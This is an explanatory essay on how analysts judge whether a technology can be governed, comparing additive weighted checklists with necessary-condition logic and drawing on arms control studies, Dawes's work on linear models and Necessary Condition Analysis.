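# Additive Checklists and Necessary Conditions in Judging Whether a Technology Can Be Governed

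## What is rated when a technology is called governable

Governability is the degree to which people can hold a technology's development, spread or use within agreed limits. They do this with treaties, export rules, inspectorates and sometimes tacit understandings between rivals. A regime is the set of rules, agreements and bodies through which states or other actors govern a technology or a resource. Governments and researchers want to know in advance whether a regime for a new technology could work. They usually look at older technologies, pick out the features that seemed to go with success or failure, and count how many the new technology shares.

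Two analysts can agree on every fact about a technology and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it can be governed. Suppose they agree that cheating would be hard to detect, that only a handful of countries would have to take part, and that those countries see the danger alike. They rate each factor from 0 to 1, where higher means more favourable to governance: 0.2 for detecting cheating, 0.9 for the small number of countries, and 0.9 for their agreement. These ratings are not probabilities. The first analyst takes the average, about 0.67, compares it with a pass mark of 0.5, and calls the technology governable. The second thinks no government will hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are holding back too. This analyst therefore calls the technology ungovernable on the 0.2 alone, however high the other two ratings are.

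The two analysts differ over the scoring rule, the method that turns several ratings into one verdict. The first uses an additive checklist, which sums or averages the ratings, so a high rating on one factor can make up for a low rating on another. The second treats the ability to detect cheating as a necessary condition, so high ratings on other factors cannot make up for its absence.

Judging whether a technology can be governed takes four steps. The analyst first chooses the factors, which are features of the technology or its politics that might affect whether a regime succeeds. The analyst then rates the technology on each factor, combines the ratings, and compares the result with a standard of success. Analysts can disagree at any step, but disagreement over how to combine the ratings is the easiest to miss, because someone writing in prose can weigh factors against each other without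 stating a rule.

### Where the factors come from

Researchers argue from past technologies often enough that the practice has its own review literature. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) collected 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone. Each work had to take AI risk or governance as its main subject and engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory. The works cover the early years of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz also repeats two warnings from that literature, that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that a lesson from one case rests on a sample of one.

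The factor lists in arms control research partly address the second warning, because they draw on many weapons at once. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) derives six criteria from cases ranging from poison and the crossbow to nuclear weapons. Effectiveness is probably the most important. States rarely give up a weapon that wins wars or reaches enemies they could not reach before. Wide deployment also makes a ban harder, because armies want to keep weapons they already field, though they sometimes accept limits on their use. A weapon is medically compatible if field hospitals can treat the wounds it causes with ordinary methods. Such weapons tend to escape regulation, while states readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot show. Disruptive weapons, which threaten the existing military or social order, have nearly always reached the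 battlefield despite attempts to suppress them. Notoriety, or public disapproval, makes regulation easier. Novelty has a mixed record. States accepted early limits on aerial bombardment and on chemical and biological weapons, but resisted early limits on submarines, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons.

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Rebecca Crootof (2015), also a legal scholar, asked the narrower question of what makes an outright ban on a weapon succeed, and listed eight traits.

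1. The weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.
2. It is inherently indiscriminate, so that its users cannot aim it at a military target or cannot control its effects.
3. It is not very effective.
4. Armies have other means of reaching the same military objective.
5. The ban is clear and narrow.
6. Earlier rules already cover the weapon or something like it.
7. The public is concerned and civil society groups are involved.
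8. Enough states commit themselves, including the ones that matter most.

The first four describe the weapon, and the rest describe the law and politics around it. Crootof gives some more weight than others. In her account, arguing that a weapon is already unlawful because of the injuries it causes does little to bring about a ban. By contrast, most failed bans were on extremely effective weapons that could do what nothing else at the time could.

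In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) built on both lists and sorted the factors under two headings, desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which may come from the injuries it inflicts, its indiscriminate effects or its threat to political stability. Feasibility depends on whether states can be clear about the restraint they want, comply with it and verify that others comply, and on how many states must cooperate. They argue that arms control has the best chance of success when both are high. They add that success tends to build on earlier success with similar weapons.

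The lists overlap a good deal, but rating a technology on them takes more judgment than the overlap suggests. Scharre and Lamberth count disruptiveness as helpful because it is one of the things that make states want control, while Watts considers it a strong sign that control will fail. Novelty has no settled direction at all, so it doesn't belong on a scale where higher must always mean better. Even when everyone agrees on a factor's direction, two careful readers of the same history can rate it differently. Watts thinks chemical weapons never offered enough military advantage to count as effective, and partly explains the ban on them that way. Crootof thinks they proved useful in many situations and treats the ban as an exception to the rule that effective weapons survive. Both wrote long after the ban took hold, and it is hard to know how much the outcome influenced their ratings.

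### Verifiability, number of actors and consensus

Three factors are enough to show how scoring rules differ, and all three make sense for technologies that are not weapons. (Medical compatibility means nothing for a reactor or a computer program.)

Verifiability is how well parties can tell, by any means, whether others keep to the rules. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre and Lamberth argue that states keep to limits mainly for fear that rivals will answer a breach in kind, and such a bargain works only if each side can see what the other is doing. This can be done without inspectors, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their early missile treaties using satellites and other means of their own. Scharre and Lamberth also cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's point that the openness that reassures a rival may also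 show that rival where to strike. Watts's six criteria omit verifiability, and Crootof's eight include it only through clarity, since a clearly drawn ban helps other states recognise violations.

The number of actors is how many parties must cooperate for the regime to work. A lower number earns a higher rating, and Lamberth and Scharre write, "The fewer countries necessary, the better." The number can be low because military power is concentrated in two or three states, as it was in the Cold War, or because only a few states can build the technology. It is different from the number of states that sign a treaty. Crootof expects a ban to gain strength as more states support it, which is compatible with preferring few necessary parties, since a regime that needs two states and attracts a hundred does well on both counts.

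Consensus is how far the actors who matter agree on the danger and on the limits it calls for. The arms control lists include similar factors, Watts's notoriety and Crootof's state commitment, but consensus draws more on work on the norms of technology governance. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research institute RAND, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. The first of the study's three themes is sustained consensus on norms, for which Vermeer also cites earlier research. Actors can agree on the danger but not on the limits. In Vermeer's account, genetic engineers broadly agreed that their field carried serious risks even when they disagreed on how to deal with them. An analyst who looked only at views of the danger would rate consensus in genetic engineering too high.

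Hatz's review gives some independent support for this selection. Verification is a dominant theme in the proposals it covers for institutions and agreements, and several of the works name disagreement about the risks of AI as a difference from the nuclear case. However, the selection leaves out military value, which Watts puts first, as do Scharre and Lamberth. Consensus partly reflects military value, because a state that prizes a technology seldom agrees that it needs limits, but a state may also fully recognise a danger and still want the weapon.

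### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The lists give little guidance on how to combine their factors. Crootof notes in a footnote that hers does not discuss their relative weight. Watts writes in a closing subsection, "Equivocations", that "some balancing is required" and that strong signs of tolerance may outweigh weaker signs of resistance, which in effect lets some factors compensate for others. Watts (2016) took the same approach in *Autonomous weapons*, finding signs in both directions and deciding "on balance". But Crootof writes of state commitment that "without it, no ban can be concluded, let alone be effective", so other factors cannot make up for its absence.

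A necessary condition is one without which the outcome does not occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door that one can open without force only by using the key. Using the key does not guarantee entry, since someone may have bolted the door from inside. A sufficient condition does guarantee the outcome. If a group of friends will celebrate should Audrey win her race, her winning is enough for a celebration, though they might celebrate for some other reason if she loses.

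If verifiability is necessary for a successful regime, its absence is sufficient for failure. Several factors are jointly necessary when each is necessary, so the lack of any one defeats the regime. Even when all are present, they may not be sufficient. Scharre and Lamberth state that favourable conditions do not guarantee success, because states may still choose not to comply. Vermeer likewise writes that the tools that govern software, designs and other nonphysical assets are often "necessary but not sufficient".

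### What counts as success

At the fourth step the analyst needs to know what the regime was supposed to achieve, and the literature has no common answer. Crootof uses a demanding standard, under which a successful ban is "both enacted and effective at limiting the usage of the banned weapon". She finds it difficult to call a ban successful if most states ratify it but those that make or use the weapon do not. For Scharre and Lamberth, arms control succeeds when it restrains how states develop, produce, deploy or use a weapon. They place success on a spectrum, and a treaty with some violators can still be worth having. Watts points out that limits on how armies use a weapon may work even if every attempt to ban it fails, so the weapon could be ungovernable by one standard and governable by the other. Vermeer defines governance failure as a bad outcome that results from a breach of existing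 controls. Read literally, that definition excludes failures where there were no controls to breach.

The rating also depends on the period assessed. Scharre and Lamberth list the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as successful during the Cold War but as having collapsed afterwards, so an analyst whose study ended in 1985 would rate it a success.

Whether the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions counts as a success depends on what is rated. The United States, Russia and China did not sign it. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, reports that both Russia and Ukraine have openly used the weapons, but it also counts 111 signatories and holds that the treaty has done real damage to users' reputations. Scharre and Lamberth class the convention as generally successful with some exceptions. Crootof's test, strictly applied, suggests that it is not successful, although she wrote in 2015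 of its growing success.

If the convention counts as a success, it worked without three major military powers, so their participation can't be a necessary condition. An analyst who counts it as a failure can still treat their participation as necessary. The same choice affects the additive checklist's pass mark, which an analyst can reasonably set lower for partial restraint than for a complete ban.

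## How an additive checklist reaches a verdict

To apply an additive checklist, the analyst multiplies each factor's rating by a weight and adds up the products. For the three factors, the formula is

score = (weight of verifiability × its rating) + (weight of number of actors × its rating) + (weight of consensus × its rating)

The weights add up to 1, so the score, like the ratings, lies between 0 and 1. The analyst judges the regime feasible if the score reaches the pass mark. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that compare countries, this weighted sum is by far the most widespread way of adding indicators together.

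An analyst rates a hypothetical treaty on three equally weighted factors. Verifiability gets 0.9 because the parties can easily check on one another, number of actors gets 0.8 because only a few states have to join, and consensus gets 0.1 because those states barely agree that there is a danger. The score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.6, so the treaty passes if the pass mark is 0.5. It would pass even with no consensus at all, because the other two ratings contribute 0.57. An analyst who required a consensus rating above 0.1 would reject it.

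### Weights as rates of exchange

The ratio of two weights determines how much one factor must rise to make up for a fall in another. If consensus falls by 0.1, verifiability must rise by 0.1 times the weight of consensus divided by the weight of verifiability to keep the score the same. With equal weights, that is a rise of 0.1. If the analyst gives consensus a weight of 0.5 and the other two factors 0.25 each, verifiability must rise by 0.2. The ratio is the same all along the scale, so making up for the loss of the last 0.1 of consensus takes no more verifiability than making up for the loss of the first 0.1.

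The OECD points out that people usually think of a weight as a measure of importance, but in a sum it sets how much of one criterion can make up for a loss in another. Someone who calls consensus twice as important as verifiability may never have meant that a little more verifiability could make up for falling just short of full consensus.

With a weight of 0.5 on consensus, the invented treaty scores 0.475 and fails. If the other two factors share the remaining weight equally, it passes once the weight on consensus drops to about 0.47.

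High ratings can make up for a low one only to a limited extent, because no rating can exceed 1. With three equally weighted factors, a regime with a zero on one factor can score at most 0.67, so a pass mark above 0.67 rules it out. At a pass mark of 0.5, a regime with two perfect ratings passes whatever its third rating is.

The yes-or-no version of the checklist replaces ratings with ticks. The analyst might tick a box for each factor that rates at least 0.5 and pass any regime with two boxes out of three. The invented treaty passes this test too. A count is easy to explain, and one wild rating can't change it much. But it discards a lot of information, since a consensus of 0.1 and a consensus of 0.49 both leave the box empty. It can also give a different result from the average. Ratings of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 tick two boxes but average only 0.4, while ratings of 1, 0.45 and 0.45 tick one box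 and average 0.63.

### The case for adding

Many factors make it more likely that a technology can be governed without determining whether it can. Public disapproval, for example, makes a weapon easier to regulate, according to Watts. It seems natural to let each such factor add something to the case that the technology can be governed.

Averaging also reduces the noise in the ratings. If each rating is typically off by 0.15 and the errors are independent, the average of three ratings is typically off by about 0.09 (0.15 divided by the square root of 3). A verdict that depends on a single rating is subject to the full 0.15 error. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the ratings share, such as those of an analyst who already knows the outcome.

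The best evidence for adding comes from psychology. The psychologist Robyn Dawes compared experts' predictions with weighted sums of the same information. A "proper" linear model uses weights fitted to past cases to predict as accurately as possible. An "improper" one gets its weights another way, such as by intuition, at random, or by making them all equal. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reported that even improper models predict better than experts.

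In one of the studies, faculty at Oregon rated graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated only 0.19 with these later ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. (Only 23 of the 111 students could be included in that comparison.) A fitted sum of test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 when Dawes tested it on new cases, and the equally weighted sum reached 0.48. The table gives the correlations for this study and the four others that Dawes presented with it.

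| What had to be predicted | Experts or other judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

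The column for random weights is the most surprising. For each study, Dawes and a colleague built 10,000 weighted sums, choosing the weights at random except that every factor had to count in the right direction. On average, these sums did at least as well as the human judges.

Dawes's explanation is that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In a 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model that combined the recorded features did.

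To predict whether couples were happy, Dawes subtracted how often they argued from how often they had sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. In a later study of 28 couples, the correlation between this difference and happiness was 0.81, possibly because the couples rated their happiness after counting. Harford (2026) retells the example in *The surprising power of simple predictions* and advises asking about happiness first.

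The other example was a policy decision. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet that would better stop people from firing back, and opponents objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which qualities mattered and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders equally. They found a bullet that did better than the one in use on all three, and the city council accepted it.

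Equal weights are especially useful when there are few cases. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per factor before they predict better than equal ones. The studies in the table fit this fairly well. Fitted weights predicted better with 861 patients and 11 scores, but worse with 90 students and 10 variables. Fitting weights for a three-factor checklist would therefore require 45 to 60 past regimes, and researchers would have to agree on which of them succeeded.

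### Why a sum can stand in for other rules

Dawes had set out the theory earlier, in a talk titled *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972). A sum does well when more of each factor is always better, or at least never worse, whatever the other factors are. It will then usually put cases in nearly the right order, even if the true relationship is quite different from a sum. In the ellipse experiment, for example, the experimenters valued each ellipse by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products, so an ellipse with zeros on two of them was worth nothing however high the third. The plain sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values.

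Errors in the weights matter less than one might expect, for a similar reason. If one of two uncorrelated factors should count double and an analyst doubles the other instead, the resulting scores still correlate at 0.80 with the correct ones. The correlation is higher if the factors are positively correlated.

Dawes's remaining argument applies to the choice between adding up factors and requiring a minimum of each. Suppose a regime needs both verifiability and consensus above some minimum. On a graph with one factor on each axis, the successes fill a rectangle in the top right corner. An analyst with perfect ratings could draw its edges exactly. Dawes showed that when the ratings contain errors, the best dividing line between successes and failures becomes a curve, and with enough error it approaches the sloping straight line that a weighted sum produces.

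This happens because the analyst can now only estimate the chance that both factors clear their minimums. Assuming the errors are independent, if the ratings imply a 95% chance for verifiability and 60% for consensus, the chance for both is 57%, about the same as the 56% from a 75% chance for each. So confidence about one factor can make up for doubt about the other, even though both are necessary. It can't make up for near-certainty that the other falls short. If a consensus rating of 0.1 means a 5% chance that consensus is sufficient, the chance for both can't exceed 5%, whatever the verifiability rating.

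A sum that predicts outcomes well is weak evidence that the factors actually combine by addition. In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) used two invented data sets to show that a wrong model's predictions can correlate better with the data than the right model's.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that the weights are arbitrary. The OECD calls them "essentially value judgements" and adds that equal weights may only disguise the lack of any basis for choosing. When it tested different weighting methods on an index of countries' technological achievement, South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and second with weights derived from comparing the indicators in pairs.

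Defenders can reply that most reasonable weights put cases in a similar order, as Dawes found. That is somewhat reassuring when ranking fifty technologies, but not when judging a single treaty close to the pass mark. A better reply is to choose weights with more care and then vary them. The British government's guidance note *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) rejects simple scoring and weighting and recommends "swing weights", which depend on how much the difference between the best and worst options matters. For example, safety is important in a family car, but it should have little weight if all the cars on offer are about equally safe. Under the note's method, analysts then change the weights to see whether the result holds. In its worked example, raising one weight from 50% to 60% and reducing two others moves the second option into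 first place by half a point out of 100. An analyst could report that the invented treaty passes as long as consensus has a weight below about 0.47, and readers could decide whether they accept a weight in that range.

Overlapping factors cause a different problem, because a sum counts twice whatever they share. Suppose the analyst splits verifiability into visibility to satellites and access for inspectors, and rates each 0.9. The treaty's average rises from 0.6 to 0.675, although nothing about the treaty has changed. The usual remedy is to drop one of the overlapping factors or reduce its weight. The OECD warns against doing this because of a correlation alone, since two indicators can move together and still measure different things, such as the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. The analyst has to decide whether satellites and inspectors provide the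 same assurance or two kinds of it. Defenders could point out that overlap also helps, because the more closely factors move together, the less the choice of weights matters.

The most important objection for governance is that a good average can hide a score near zero. The OECD gives the example of two countries, one with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with four 6s, which get the same overall score. Similarly, the invented treaty scores the same as a treaty with 0.6 on every factor, which has no obvious point of failure. Additive scoring assumes what the OECD calls preference independence, meaning that the rate of exchange between two factors does not depend on the level of any other factor. This assumption may well be false in governance. Inspection rights, for example, might be worth a great deal to states that agree on the limits and very little to states that don't.

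A judgment is compensatory if strong points can make up for weak ones, and noncompensatory if they can't. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, describes a noncompensatory model that Einhorn proposed in 1970, in which a candidate has to clear a separate cut-off on every attribute. Einhorn found it more appropriate when wrongly accepting a candidate would have serious consequences. Ganzach and Czaczkes (1995), in *On detecting nonlinear noncompensatory judgment strategies*, name two models from Einhorn's 1970 work as the ones researchers usually used to detect noncompensatory judgments.

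To test whether people judge this way, Ogilvie asked them to rate 40 job applicants based on six pieces of information. Overall, the additive model described their ratings better than the cut-off model. In the first experiment, the two models did equally well when the instructions stressed the consequences of a bad decision, but in the second they did equally well when the consequences were minor and the information was labelled. These results are mixed evidence about how people judge and little evidence about how regimes succeed. Einhorn's point about the consequences of bad decisions still applies to regimes, because a state that disarms in reliance on a regime that then fails has made a serious mistake.

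One reply is to raise the pass mark. At 0.7 the invented treaty fails, but so does a treaty that scores 0.65 on every factor, which may be sound. The more common reply is to set minimums first and add the scores afterwards. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, suggests absolute minimums that eliminate options before the analysis begins, and says that this deals with the problem "to some extent". It probably does, but it also concedes the critics' main point, because a factor with an absolute minimum is a necessary condition.

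Finally, Dawes's results depend on conditions that governance cases may not meet. Dawes puts the factors on a common scale before adding them, so that all vary about equally across cases. Analysts who rate from 0 to 1 by eye rarely do this. Dawes's method also requires knowing whether more of each factor makes governance easier or harder, which rules out novelty as a factor.

The factors should not be strongly negatively correlated either, but McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that in real decisions they usually are, because once the decision maker discards options that are worse all round, those that remain gain on one factor by losing on another. McClelland calculates that with two factors correlated at −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only about 12% of the variation in the options' true value.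 Even the Denver result looks less secure, because if stopping power deserved a weight of 0.7 and avoiding severe injury 0.3, equal weights would lead to choosing a bullet with only 65% of the value of the best one.

McClelland accepts the case for equal weights in prediction but objects to extending it to decisions. Governance involves both. Predicting from past regimes whether a new one will work resembles Dawes's studies. Choosing between draft treaties looks more like the decisions McClelland has in mind, because tougher inspections would improve verifiability but might reduce consensus. McClelland suggests that weights based only on the order of importance may be accurate enough for most decisions. With three factors, these would be 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The invented treaty then fails if consensus is ranked first and passes if it is ranked second or third, so the analyst knows that the verdict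 depends on whether consensus is the most important factor.

A verdict on whether a technology can be governed is also absolute, so a checklist needs the right pass mark. It could rank every past regime correctly and still set that mark too high or too low. Dawes defended correlation as a measure by noting that most social choices are comparative. Admissions committees, for example, want the best applicants, so a method that ranks them well is good enough.

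Some critics said that other experts or longer-range outcomes would give different results. Dawes answered that they had had 25 years to produce an example and had not done so. A defender of checklists can add that the usual alternative in governance is unaided judgment, which has done badly wherever psychologists have tested it on the same information. That is a good reason to use some explicit rule but a weaker reason to use a sum, because the studies in Dawes's table compared sums with human judges and not with rules that set minimums.

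## How necessary-condition logic reaches a verdict

A strict necessary-condition rule uses no weights or total. The analyst sets a minimum level for each factor and checks each rating against it. If any rating falls below its minimum, the regime fails. The invented treaty was rated 0.9 for verifiability, 0.8 for number of actors and 0.1 for consensus. If every minimum is 0.5, the treaty fails because of its consensus rating, even though its average of 0.6 was enough to pass the additive checklist.

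When all the minimums are equal, the analyst only has to compare the lowest rating with that minimum. If it falls short, improving the other ratings doesn't change the verdict. Negotiators could raise verifiability from 0.9 to 1 and the treaty would still fail. On the equally weighted checklist, an extra 0.1 on any factor adds the same 0.033 to the score. So the choice of rule affects what negotiators should work on as well as the verdict.

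### Ruled out or not ruled out

Suppose the treaty had rated 0.6 on consensus. It would have cleared every minimum, but the analyst still couldn't conclude that it would succeed. Necessary conditions support only two verdicts, "ruled out" and "not ruled out". Erasmus University Rotterdam's *NCA FAQs*, a guide to Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA), says the method can predict the absence of an outcome but not its presence. Even a treaty that rates a perfect 1 on all three factors is only "not ruled out". It could still fail because the weapon it covers is too useful for any army to give up, and military value isn't one of the three factors.

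To get from "not ruled out" to "will succeed", the analyst has to claim that the conditions are jointly sufficient. This is a much bolder claim, because it means that a regime that meets them all cannot fail for any reason outside the list. It is also easy to make by accident, since a reader who sees that a treaty meets every condition will tend to take that as a forecast of success.

One regime that clearly succeeded without verifiability would refute the claim that verifiability is necessary for success. A regime that failed despite excellent verifiability is not evidence against the claim, because a condition can be necessary without guaranteeing success.

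Adding conditions to the list can change a verdict from "not ruled out" to "ruled out" but never the reverse. An analyst who keeps adding conditions to be thorough will therefore rule out more and more regimes, whether or not the added conditions are necessary.

### Why nothing else can substitute

Calling a factor necessary is a claim about how regimes work, so it needs a mechanism. Jan Dul, who developed NCA, requires an explanation of why the factor helps to make the outcome possible, why its absence prevents the outcome, and why nothing else can substitute for it. The first two questions will have good answers for any important factor, so it is mainly the third that shows whether a factor is necessary. Dul (2026), in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, illustrates the third with the claim that students must attend class to do well at school. Borrowed notes can make up for a short absence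 but can't replace the explanations and corrections given in class. The argument holds for conventional teaching, but Dul accepts that it may not hold for online courses designed to work without class meetings.

For verifiability, the mechanism is the one that Scharre and Lamberth describe, reciprocity backed by the fear of retaliation. Suppose a state gains a certain amount by cheating and loses a larger amount if its rivals detect the breach and retaliate. Complying pays only if

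chance of detection × loss from retaliation > gain from cheating

If the loss is 10, the chance of detection must exceed 20% when the gain is 2 and 60% when the gain is 6. Harsher retaliation can make up for weaker detection to some extent, but no threat of retaliation deters cheating that nobody can detect.

The claim that verifiability is necessary is defensible only for limits on something that the parties want and would cheat to get. Restraint doesn't depend on reciprocity if the parties trust one another, if cheating would gain them so little that nobody bothers, or if a state gives up a technology that it never much wanted. Even when verifiability is necessary, no particular method of verification is. *Chapter 2 Theory*, part of an online guide to NCA, points out that an apple pie requires an apple but not a green apple. Similarly, limits can often be verified without on-site inspection,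 as the early missile treaties showed.

The number of actors matters because one outsider can undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) described this kind of problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, using an imaginary low-lying island where each citizen owns a slice of the coast and decides how high to build the dike along it. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so if three citizens build to 3 metres and a fourth builds to 1 metre, everyone has 1 metre of protection. Flood protection here is a weakest-link good, which means the smallest contribution sets the level for all.

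A ban on a technology is a weakest-link good if a single outsider could cause the whole harm, or could gain such an advantage that the others would have to follow. Many technologies aren't like this. If the harm grows with total use, as it does with many pollutants, the other parties still get most of the ban's benefit when a holdout is responsible for 5% of the total.

Even for a weakest-link technology, the mechanism shows only that every actor able to do the harm must hold back, not that there must be few such actors. A larger number does make full participation less likely. If each actor independently has a 95% chance of joining, five actors will all join 77% of the time, and fifty will all join only 8% of the time. But a strong coalition might bring in all fifty with trade sanctions or by controlling a material they all need. Having few actors is the easiest way to get full participation,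 but probably not the only one, so an analyst who sets a minimum for this factor is using it as a stand-in for full participation, which is the actual necessary condition.

Consensus has the most obvious substitutes. Governments that see no danger don't sign, or they leave once the limits become a burden. But a government may accept limits it considers pointless in return for aid or to avoid sanctions. Some other government has to provide the aid or threaten the sanctions, and it is unlikely to do so unless it takes the danger seriously. This suggests that consensus is necessary among states that aid or sanctions can't bring into the regime, and merely helpful among the rest. The invented treaty needs only a few states. A consensus rating of 0.1 probably does make it fail if they are all great powers, but it may survive if one is a great power and the others depend on it.

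### Necessary Condition Analysis

A plausible mechanism can still be wrong, so it would be useful to check claims of necessity against past cases. Dul introduced Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA) for this purpose in 2016, and hundreds of published articles have since applied it, many of them in business and management.

Suppose researchers have rated several dozen past regimes from 0 to 1 for both verifiability and success. They plot each regime as a dot, with verifiability on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical one. If high verifiability is necessary for high success, the upper left corner will be empty, because a dot there would be a regime that succeeded with low verifiability. The lower right corner, where regimes failed despite high verifiability, is irrelevant to this test.

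The researchers then draw a ceiling line between the empty corner and the dots. It can be a staircase that follows the outermost dots exactly, or a straight line fitted through them, which may leave a few dots above it. Dots far below the line don't affect it. Suppose the line turns out to be

highest possible success = 0.4 + verifiability

A regime with verifiability of 0.2 can then reach a success level of at most 0.6, and reaching 0.8 requires verifiability of at least 0.4. Success levels up to 0.4 don't require any verifiability.

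The effect size is the empty area as a share of the whole plot. In this example the empty corner is a triangle with two sides of 0.6, so the effect size is 0.6 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.18. Dul roughly classes effects below 0.1 as small, from 0.1 to 0.3 as medium, from 0.3 to 0.5 as large and above 0.5 as very large, but warns that the same figure can matter more in one context than in another.

To check whether the empty corner could be due to chance, the researchers randomly reassign the success ratings among the regimes many times and calculate how often the effect is at least as large as the one observed. They need at least four regimes to get this probability below 5%, because three regimes allow only six arrangements, while four allow 24. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, concluding that a condition is necessary requires a low probability on this test, a large enough effect and a theoretical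 justification.

Finally, the researchers turn the ceiling line into a bottleneck table, which lists how much of each condition a given level of the outcome requires. *Chapter 4 Data analysis*, from the same online guide, gives an example based on 108 salespeople. Up to 40% of the range of sales performance, neither ambition nor sociability is necessary. Performance at 70% of the range requires at least 29.4% of the range of ambition and 23.2% of the range of sociability. The highest performance requires 66.8% and 98.4%, respectively. One salesperson in the data has enough ambition to reach the next level of performance but not enough sociability, so becoming more ambitious would not get them there. When there are several conditions, the one with the lowest ceiling limits the outcome.

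Critics object that an ordinary correlation can also leave the corner empty. If success merely tends to rise with verifiability, the dots form a tilted cloud with few in the upper left, even though nothing prevents them from landing there. Feraco (2026), in *The Bare Necessities of NCA*, simulated data with a correlation of about 0.40 and no built-in necessity. The average effect size fell from 0.201 with 250 cases to 0.172 with 10,000 because larger samples gradually fill the corner, but both values are medium on Dul's scale. Using seven answer categories instead of four doubled the average effect, from 0.080 to 0.165, while the correlation barely changed.

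The problem also affects published findings. *Adding some rigor to Necessary Condition Analysis* compared 25 necessity effects from the literature with the range that the correlations alone could produce, and 20 fell within it. *Questionable necessity effects on creativity in the workplace* makes the same objection to a 2026 study of 1,384 people, which concluded that belief in one's own creativity appeared necessary for being creative at work.

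Dul and colleagues have replied to several versions of this criticism. Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin (2017), in *Necessity as a Function of Skewness*, showed that even unrelated variables can leave the corner empty. ERIM's *Publications about misinterpretations and critique on NCA*, a page from the management research institute at Dul's university, accepts this but says the random reassignment test detects such cases. But the test can't separate necessity from correlation, because it only checks whether the two variables are unrelated. Dul and colleagues reply that no test of this type can identify which relation holds, and that users also need to check the other two requirements.

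*Chapter 6 NCA's statistics* adds that necessity can exist only between variables with fixed upper and lower limits. When variables have no limits, such as normally distributed ones, an empty corner appears only because the sample is finite. The chapter also argues that a correlation is not evidence against necessity, because a ceiling can produce one. In its simulations, an additive relationship produced a correlation of 0.34, and a ceiling produced one of 0.38.

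These replies are fair, but if a ceiling and a mere tendency can produce similar plots, the case for necessity depends mainly on the argument that nothing can substitute for the factor. The problem is worse in governance, because there are few past regimes, analysts rate them by eye, and the simulations in *Chapter 6 NCA's statistics* suggest that small samples exaggerate the effect size. A plot of twenty treaties could hardly establish that a factor is necessary, though a clear success in the upper left corner, where the factor is low, could refute the claim.

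### Trivial necessity

Some conditions are necessary but useless to an analyst. Dul calls a claim of necessity trivial if the condition is nearly always present or the outcome nearly always absent. Oxygen is necessary for attending an online meeting, but it is nearly always present, so no one needs to check for it. Eating well throughout life may be necessary for reaching 125, but hardly anyone lives that long.

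In governance, an example of the first kind is the claim that a treaty needs governments that can communicate with each other. Governments could do so in the treaties that failed as well as in those that succeeded. The second kind can result from a demanding standard of success. If success means that no party ever commits a violation, there may be no successes, and then every factor on the list will pass a test for necessity.

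Trivial necessary conditions can look strange in real data. *Fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis of implementation outcomes in an integrated mental healthcare trial in South Africa* used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to look for conditions that were necessary for patients' depression scores to fall. QCA codes cases as combinations of conditions and uses logic to find which combinations go with an outcome. A condition counts as necessary if it is present consistently enough when the outcome is, usually with a consistency of at least 0.90. High stigma in the clinics reached 0.94, so by this test it was necessary for patients to get better. The study describes this result as probably trivial, since stigma was high in most cases whether or not patients improved.

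A claim can also become trivial when its defenders repair it. Dul allows three ways of dealing with a few counterexamples: broadening the condition, narrowing the outcome, or restricting the claim to fewer cases. Suppose a treaty succeeds without inspections. Someone who holds that verifiability is necessary could count intelligence gathering as verification, define success as full compliance and argue that the treaty fell short, or limit the claim to weapons that could decide a war. Any of these may be reasonable, but Dul warns that a condition can become so broad that almost anything helpful counts as part of it. If consensus means whatever agreement states show by joining, no treaty can lack it, and it is necessary by definition.

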